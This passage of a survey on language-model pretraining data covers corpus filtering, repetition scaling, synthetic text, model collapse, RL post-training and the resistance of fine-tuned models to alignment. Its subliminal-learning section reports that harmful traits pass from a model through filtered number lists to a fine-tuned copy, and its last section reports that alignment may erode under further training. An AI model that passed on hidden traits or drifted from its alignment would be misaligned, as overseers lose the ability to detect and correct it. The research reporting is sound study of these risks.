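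DCLM was designed for experiments on selecting training text. Its starting pool contains 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and every participating team trains the same models with the same settings on the text it selects. Li, Fang and colleagues ran 416 experiments of their own. They tried asking a language model whether each page was useful, ranking pages by links, and keeping text that another model could predict easily, but a much simpler classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words worked best. At 7 billion parameters and 280 billion training tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the classifier.

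The quality classifier's training examples mattered more than its sophistication. Its examples of good text were mainly instructions with model-written answers, together with popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its examples of bad text were ordinary web pages. It therefore gives higher scores to pages that explain something, as an answer to a question would. Human judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing text that produced good models.

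The final corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU, just below the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train. Researchers with small budgets can use the method too, because corpora ranked similarly at different model scales. Scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 400 million and 0.96 with scores at 1.4 billion.

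FineWeb-Edu applies the same idea to educational value. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate about half a million pages from 0 to 5 for how useful they would be in primary or secondary school teaching. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages with at least 3 points, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. In a test on a model with under 2 billion parameters, this filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Both tests cover material taught in schools, so these gains are unsurprising. They are much weaker evidence of how well the model would write a letter or follow a conversation.

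Filtering for "quality" can also favor certain writers. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the kind of classifier used for GPT-3, which gave higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from bigger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The scores didn't correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or to literary prizes.

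Pages that fail these filters never reach the model, so their preference matters even if the filters are meant only to improve the model's scores and not to judge literary merit. Newer classifiers are trained on different examples, so someone would have to run the same test on each to know whether the newspaper results apply to it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues make a related criticism, that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu narrow their range of subjects by relying on a single score. They scored documents separately on nine qualities, including knowledge, reasoning and practical helpfulness, then chose 2 trillion tokens that balanced those scores against variety. Their 3-billion-parameter models did 1.8% better on average than models trained on the strongest rival corpora. They measured this modest gain themselves, and because they changed the rules, the deduplication and the sampling together, it's unclear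 how much of it came from variety.

Some developers use similar classifiers to remove dangerous knowledge, such as details of biological weapons, rather than bad writing.

### Other sources, and how much of each

Even a well-filtered crawl is short of some things. Common Crawl mostly lacks PDFs, and its extraction tools can spoil code. Developers therefore add text from other places, such as program code from public repositories, scientific papers, encyclopedias and books. They then decide how often training should draw on each source. For any source,

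passes over the source = its share of training × total training tokens ÷ its size in tokens

*UberWeb* gives figures that show how quickly repetition becomes a problem for smaller languages. FineWeb2, a public web corpus, has about 1,005 billion tokens of Russian and 39 billion of Bengali. If a developer gave each language 1% of a 20-trillion-token training run, or 200 billion tokens, the model would see about a fifth of the Russian text once and all the Bengali text about five times.

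Some accounts of GPT-3 also confuse a dataset's size with its share of training. Baack and Common Crawl both state that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl. Common Crawl made up that much of the available text, but 60% of the text used in training.

Adding respectable sources to web text doesn't guarantee a better corpus. Li, Fang and colleagues compared four public corpora by training 7-billion-parameter models on them. RefinedWeb, made entirely from Common Crawl, beat RedPajama and Dolma (the Allen Institute for AI's first corpus, with 3 trillion tokens), which both also included sources such as Wikipedia. RefinedWeb's better text extraction probably explains some of the difference, because RedPajama and Dolma used text that Common Crawl had already extracted.

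The share of books has fallen steeply, at least in the corpora whose makers describe them. Freeburg puts it at roughly 15% of The Pile, 4.5% of the text for Meta's first Llama model in 2023, and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024. Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, has no separate source of books. Text from PDFs has partly replaced books as a source of long documents. Vision models now transcribe PDF pages, and they tend to add explicit formatting, such as symbols marking headings and lists. About 74% of the documents in Dolma 3's PDF portion contain such markup. Llama 3's developers instead stripped formatting from their web text because their tests suggested it harmed the model.

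### Rewriting pages with a model

A developer can have a language model rewrite a bad page instead of discarding it. Su and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia did this for Nemotron-CC, a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion were synthetic. A model rewrote low-scoring pages in the style of an encyclopedia. For high-scoring pages, it wrote question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts, so that the same information appeared in several forms.

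Nemotron-CC was also built to discard fewer real pages. It combines several quality classifiers, because pages that one rated poorly often scored well on another, and it extracts text with jusText, which yielded 28.6% more high-quality tokens than trafilatura. In tests with 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC beat DCLM-Baseline by 5.6 points on MMLU. That part combines selected pages with synthetic ones, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of rewriting alone. The full corpus only matched DCLM-Baseline, but it contains four times as many distinct tokens of real text, which matters for long training runs, where a small corpus would have to repeat.

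Rewriting can also mean translation. In the *UberWeb* experiments, adding translations of randomly chosen English pages barely helped models in other languages, while translating only high-scoring English pages improved their results by about 5% relative to the baseline. A model can change a page's language or style, but a translation of an uninformative page will still be uninformative.

### How much of the progress came from the text?

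Many papers compare a new corpus with an "uncurated" one, which rarely consists of raw web pages. *UberWeb*, from the data curation company DatologyAI, reports that preparing text separately for each language improved results by up to 16.9% over "uncurated" baselines. According to a footnote, those baselines were random samples from DCLM and FineWeb2, which had already been heavily filtered. DCLM-Baseline, for example, keeps less than 2% of its original pool. The improvement over a raw crawl would presumably have been much larger. Comparing improvements over "uncurated" corpora across papers therefore requires checking how each baseline was filtered.

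Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure several years of gains on one scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public corpus, from a copy of WebText to a recent filtered crawl. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and corpus, including old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is not useful for comparing models trained on different corpora, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

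At the largest size, matching the score from the 2025 corpus would have taken 12 times as much compute with the 2019 corpus. The newer model recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase in compute. The two improvements were mostly independent, and a simple statistical model that added a contribution from the text to one from the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

This experiment is useful because it varies both things at once, but 10¹⁹ FLOP is very little compute. Training Olmo 3 32B took about 110,000 times as much. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. The 2019 corpus had about 9 billion tokens, so a run of that size wouldn't use all of it. The experiment could show the benefit of better pages, but hardly the benefit of having thousands of times more pages.

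The newer text probably also has an advantage on these tests. Its makers trained a classifier to pick pages that improve a model's performance, which this field generally measures with tests like these. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from a closer match between corpus and test, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments with word frequencies.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Many changes to architecture and training kept very large runs from failing by solving problems that don't arise in small runs. They also expect strict filtering to help large models less than small ones, because large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre pages too. Large models also need far more text. A developer who keeps only the best 1% or 2% of the web may have to train on the same pages dozens of times, and at some point another pass over a good page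 teaches the model less than a first pass over a worse one.

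## Is there enough text, and what happens when it runs short?

A developer who runs out of good pages can train on the same ones again, accept worse ones, or have a model write new ones. How soon developers face that choice depends on how much text people have put online and how fast training runs are growing.

### Supply and demand

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the two. Their first version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026, as Fortune (2024) recounts. Their 2024 revision starts from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

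250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain. Simulating the plausible range of each gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is useless for training, but developers can train on the useful part more than once. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough, and that repeating it has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. If 20% is good enough and repetition multiplies it by 4, the two adjustments nearly cancel out and leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

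Training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, which is why the median forecast for using up the stock is 2028, with a full range of 2026 to 2032. Over-training would make the date about a year earlier.

The same trend implies training sets of nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026. The training sets that developers have disclosed are smaller, including 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-8B and 23.8 trillion for Beam. The companies with the largest models mostly keep these figures secret, so growth may have slowed or may only have become harder to observe.

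The forecast also depends heavily on how strictly developers filter. DCLM-Baseline kept 1.6% of its pool after filtering and removing duplicates. The same yield from 510 trillion tokens would be about 8 trillion, less than the 13.7 trillion distinct tokens in Beam's corpus. A developer that strict has already run out of fresh text, while one who accepts 40% of the web has years left.

Other sources of text are hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is also impractical at the scale needed. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

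Text has long been scarce in most languages. After ordinary filtering, one public web corpus held only around 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Even Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models on subsets of C4 to measure how much repeated tokens help. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

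They summarized the results in a formula for effective data, D′, the number of fresh tokens that would have been worth as much:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant, about 15 in their fit. D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla formula, which also gets a similar correction for models too big for their corpus. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, the formula for D′ approximates a geometric series in which each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. With R* at 15, that percentage is about 6%.

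For a corpus of 100 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.60 trillion |

Four passes are nearly as good as four times the text. Going from 40 epochs to 100 adds 6 trillion tokens of training but only about 0.1 trillion tokens' worth of data, and no amount of repetition gets past 1.6 trillion. (People often call R* a half-life. After 15 repetitions, though, another pass is worth 37% of a fresh one, and it reaches half after about 10.)

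Repetition also changes the best model size. With 25 billion distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommends reached a lower loss, because the saved compute allowed more epochs. Adding program code can also extend a corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half the text with Python without lowering the average score on 19 language tasks. They suggest doubling a corpus with code and then training on it for four epochs, which gives eight times as many training tokens with little loss in quality.

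These results apply to repeating a whole corpus evenly. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training text 100 times made a model significantly worse. Their formula assumes that extra passes never do harm, but some of their runs got worse partway through training, including those with 44 epochs. Those models were overfitting, meaning they learned details of particular passages that don't help with new text.

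### Getting more out of a fixed corpus

Overfitting matters more if compute keeps outgrowing text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. Villalobos and colleagues expect electricity and chip production to limit compute, so *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) goes too far in calling it "effectively unbounded". But it is reasonable to ask how good a model could get from a fixed corpus with unlimited compute.

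Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens from DCLM. With the usual settings, more epochs or more parameters eventually raised the loss on new text. They fixed this mostly by increasing weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, so learned patterns fade unless the training data keeps reinforcing them. Developers typically set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With that change, the loss kept falling as models got bigger.

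Ensembles helped further. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same tokens, each with different random starting parameters and a different text order, and averaged their scores for each next token. Each model overfits in its own way, so averaging cancels some of the errors. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

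| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual settings, best model | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, estimated limit for an infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Strong weight decay, estimated limit for infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 |

The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. This is the study's headline figure, but it comes from extending fitted curves to their limits and then fitting another curve to those limits. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. This is still a large gain, but by the 6ND rule the ensemble took thousands of times as much compute as a Chinchilla-optimal model for the same corpus.

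An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues avoided this by generating new text with an ensemble of eight models, then training one small model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size.

They also report needing 17.5 times less data for further training on maths text, where an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained on 73 billion. The comparison makes the ensemble look better than it should, because the single model used another team's settings. On the smaller corpus, reducing the batch size alone improved on those settings by 4 points.

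Two papers from 2026 corrected other findings about scarce data. Several studies had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, learn more from repeated text than next-token models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced the gap with models of 257 million parameters and 100 million distinct tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the next-token model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the reported advantage came from a badly tuned competitor. (A diffusion model's figure is only an upper bound on its loss, so the small remaining difference doesn't settle which is better.)

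Masking some of the input tokens still helped a little. Xu and colleagues trained a next-token model on each passage twice, once intact and once with masking, and estimated that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The largest benchmark improvement was 10 points on a set of yes-or-no questions, which is less impressive than it looks because the model without masking had scored 45%, below chance.

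They also proposed a replacement for the Chinchilla formula when text is scarce:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The parameter term and the text term now interact instead of adding up, and ρ controls how sharply the bottleneck shifts from one to the other. When fitted to runs with up to 300 million distinct tokens, the formula predicted the loss at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form and 0.033 for Muennighoff and colleagues' version.

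*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) found a flaw in another recent recipe. For a corpus of 100 million tokens, the recipe predicted that the best achievable loss would start to rise once a developer used more than about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Extra compute can't make the best achievable loss worse, because a developer can leave it unused. The recipe kept the same weight decay for every run, so large models and long runs overfitted.

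Baron and colleagues instead fitted the best weight decay as a power law:

weight decay ∝ N^0.40 × R^0.66 × U^−0.87

where R now counts epochs. Doubling the epochs calls for 58% more weight decay, and doubling the distinct text for 45% less. They also added the number of ensemble members to the scaling law. With 10²⁰ FLOP, their recipe brought the loss below 3.20, while the older one never got below 3.35.

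Their paper includes a rule that a second ensemble member is worth training when compute exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens in the corpus. For 100 million tokens, that is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For Beam's corpus it would be about 10²⁹, tens of thousands of times what Beam's training took. The rule was fitted on at most 400 million tokens, so extending it that far is little better than a guess. It does suggest that these methods matter now for small languages and specialist subjects, and much less for the largest English corpora.

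### Text written by models

Models can produce almost any amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. It is harder to produce text that another model can learn something from.

The cautious way to generate more training text is to rephrase existing pages, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-CC. Suppose a forum post reads "same prob with my boiler, pressure was under 1 bar lol". A model asked to rewrite it like an encyclopedia might produce "Boilers commonly fail when the pressure falls below 1 bar." The new sentence is easier to learn from, but it adds the word "commonly", which a post about one boiler doesn't support.

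In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite C4 pages in several styles, including questions and answers, and mixed the rewrites with the originals. Models trained on the mixture reached the same performance about three times as fast as models trained on C4 alone.

Generating text from scratch gives a developer more control over the subject, but the model that writes the text has to supply the facts. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang et al., 2024) instead took the facts from 265 articles and books totalling 1.3 million tokens. A model listed the people, places and ideas in each source, then wrote about how they relate to one another, producing 455 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on this text raised its accuracy on questions about the sources, answered without access to them, from 39% to 56%. Training it on the original sources didn't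 help. Models often can't learn a fact in a usable form from a single statement of it, as the reversal curse also suggests.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) compared the methods using more than a thousand models. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. With a large training budget, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style text generated from scratch did notably worse on its own, with higher loss on many kinds of writing. Models larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily generate better training text.

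These results go beyond Epoch AI's conclusion, in its summary of the forecast, that synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as maths and coding. Programs can check answers in those fields, so developers can discard the wrong ones. In ordinary prose, the benefit seems to depend on keeping plenty of human text in the mixture.

### Model collapse

A small example shows the risk of leaving out human text. A corpus has 1,000 pages, including one page on each of 100 rare topics. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new pages. Each new page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of covering a given rare topic, so the chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. About 37 of the 100 topics therefore disappear. If the next model trains only on the new pages, it gives those topics a probability of zero, so they never reappear.

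| Generations of models | Rare topics lost, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 10 | 84 |

A topic that fills a tenth of the corpus would almost certainly remain after all ten generations. Finite sampling alone is enough to remove the tails of the distribution while leaving the common material, and real models introduce other errors as well.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the name model collapse to the decline that occurs when models are trained on text generated by earlier models. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement corpus, fine-tuned the next model on that corpus, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When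 the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the decline was much smaller.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) made that exception the centre of their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They argued that new text joins the old text on the web instead of replacing it. In the example above, the 100 original pages would stay in the corpus, so no topic could disappear. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they proved that replacing the data makes the extra error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total and adds at most 1/i² to the squared error. The sum

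1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in one case and less than 1.7 times in the other. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

Kim and colleagues object that these experiments did not control for compute or data, because a model trained on accumulated text gets more of both. Their own experiment is a better test. A model with 300 million parameters generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model performed much better than both the first model and the best model of that size trained without generated text.

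Collapse therefore isn't a serious threat to a developer who keeps an archive of human text. But the rare material in that archive can become a smaller share of the training data if generated text that lacks it keeps accumulating.

### How much of the web do models write?

In August 2026, Pew Research Center published an estimate of how common AI-written text is on the web. It sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran them through a detector from the company Pangram. The detector scores each text from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (written by a model), and Pew counted any page that scored at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI authorship. Among pages in the July 2026 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% met that threshold.

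That doesn't mean models wrote 35% of the web, because the calculation leaves out older pages and a page can reach 0.2 if someone had a model edit a draft. Only 10% to 15% of pages in each crawl have a machine-readable date, so the July figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages, and dated pages may differ from the rest. Another study from 2026, which Pew cites, found the same percentage for newly published websites in the Internet Archive, another public collection of web pages.

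The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms. An error of that size hardly affects an estimate of 35%. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because both detectors call most pages human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both detectors also come from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes.

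Web crawls from 2022 or earlier give developers a safe reserve of human writing, but they contain nothing about later events. Text about anything newer has to come from the current web, which contains both human-written and model-generated text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even generated text that looks harmless can change a model trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

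Models passed on worse traits the same way. When the number lists came from a model that gave harmful answers, the copy also gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, even though the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The rate was below 1% with lists from ordinary models.

The effect depends on a shared starting point. Lists from one company's model did not pass the trait on to another company's. Showing the lists to a model in its prompt didn't work either. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a short proof. Suppose the teacher and the student both start from parameters θ, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. The student takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on some input. Let J be the matrix of slopes that converts a change in parameters into a change in outputs. For a squared-error loss, the student's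 step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from different parameters, J is different too, and the argument fails.

Pretraining normally starts from new random parameters, so this proof doesn't apply when a developer pretrains a new model on an old one's writing. The risk is greater in later stages, when developers often fine-tune a model on text from another model with the same base. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the effect is fragile even then. It depends on a small number of tokens that models with different traits would have written differently, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

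## Is pretraining still the foundation when so much training follows it?

The limited supply of text led some researchers to conclude that pretraining's most productive period was over. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He argued that computers would keep improving but that there is only one internet, whose text he compared to a fossil fuel. That year, Fast Company's *How OpenAI’s Jerry Tworek found a new way forward* listed Sutskever among the researchers who thought that "supersizing" models no longer brought the gains it once had.

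By then OpenAI had another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, trying different approaches and backtracking when one fails. OpenAI trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on example conversations. The model's score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Post-training the finished R1 model took about 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for training the base model, so an extra 5% of compute greatly changed the results.

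Developers responded by putting more resources into post-training. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less total compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI hadn't disclosed either figure. Epoch attributed the drop to post-training a smaller model, which it said gave better returns at the time than pretraining a huge one, and it expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

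### Learning from one's own attempts

Reinforcement learning depends on the base model in a way that compute figures don't show. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, has the model answer the same problem several times and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer, but only 0.16% do when the chance is 0.01%.

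Each reward also carries little information. A pass or fail provides at most one bit, even if the attempt was 10,000 tokens long, whereas 10,000 tokens of pretraining text provide a target at every position. Such a sparse signal is unlikely to teach a model French or organic chemistry from nothing. It might teach new ways of combining things the model already knows, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

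### Better odds or new abilities?

Most of that argument uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and researchers average this over a set of problems. In practice they don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that k answers picked from the n would include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

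A base model might solve each of 100 problems in 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it might solve 60 of them in 90% of attempts and never solve the other 40.

| Attempts, k | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it solves fewer problems overall.

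Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, program code and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly make a model more reliable at what its base could already do, and narrow the range of problems it can solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, let a model solve problems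 that its base couldn't.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) supports them with a different method. Karan and Du left the base model unchanged and sampled whole answers in proportion to a power of their probability. If one line of reasoning is three times as probable as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 81 times as probable. This method nearly matched reinforcement learning on a standard maths test and beat it on a programming test, although it needed much more compute per answer.

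But pass@k with a large k can overstate a base model's reasoning ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues did read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning in most cases. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts they tested.

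Training for longer also changes the picture. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles and science as well as maths and code. They periodically reset the reference model that training penalizes the new one for straying from, so that it could keep moving. On some puzzles the starting model failed at every attempt and the final one nearly always succeeded. The gains in range were largest where the starting model was weakest. On maths, where it was already strong, pass@128 sometimes fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. (The starting model wasn't a base model, since DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on R1's written reasoning. ProRL therefore shows that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but not that it can do so straight after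 pretraining.)

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the new abilities might be new combinations of existing skills. The researchers invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then helped the model with combinations of three or more, which it had never practised. Practising single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-function problems. So a model can learn to combine skills by trial and error if it already has those skills.

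### What the base model brings

Two base models of the same size can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen often checked its work and backtracked, which Llama rarely did. After further pretraining on maths text selected and rewritten to contain more of these habits, Llama improved about as much as Qwen from reinforcement learning. Training Llama on examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers also helped.

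*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21 points, compared with 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to reasoning in Python-like code, which already helped the model before this training and became more frequent during it.

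Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed more than half of them word for word, so the test had probably been in its training text. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped. Many reinforcement learning papers from that period used Qwen models and similar tests, so their gains deserve some suspicion.

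Separating the effects of the training stages requires controlling all of them, which Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did on a small scale in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then varied the later training. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved first-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond what pretraining had covered, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points. On much harder problems, the models succeeded too rarely to learn.

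The same study also tested whether a model could carry its arithmetic over to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning could produce this transfer if the new setting made up about 1% of the pretraining text, but failed if the setting was almost absent. With the same total compute, dividing it between midtraining and reinforcement learning worked better on the hardest problems than using it all for reinforcement learning.

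This largely reconciles Yue with ProRL. Reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve when the practice problems are just beyond what pretraining covered, and a large model pretrained on the whole web has already covered most of what is in the popular maths tests. The experiment used tiny models and one type of problem, so the 1% figure shouldn't be applied to real corpora.

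### Do models drift back?

Post-training also has to hold. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argued that fine-tuned models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour, and called this elasticity. Their theory treats the model as a compressor of two datasets, the huge pretraining corpus and the small alignment set. When further training disturbs the model, the change in how well it compresses each one is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

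change on alignment set ÷ change on pretraining corpus ≈ size of corpus ÷ size of alignment set

If a model is pretrained on a trillion tokens and aligned on a billion, it has seen 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, so new training would wipe out the alignment long before it damaged the model's general knowledge. The proof relies on simplified assumptions about how text is distributed and stored.

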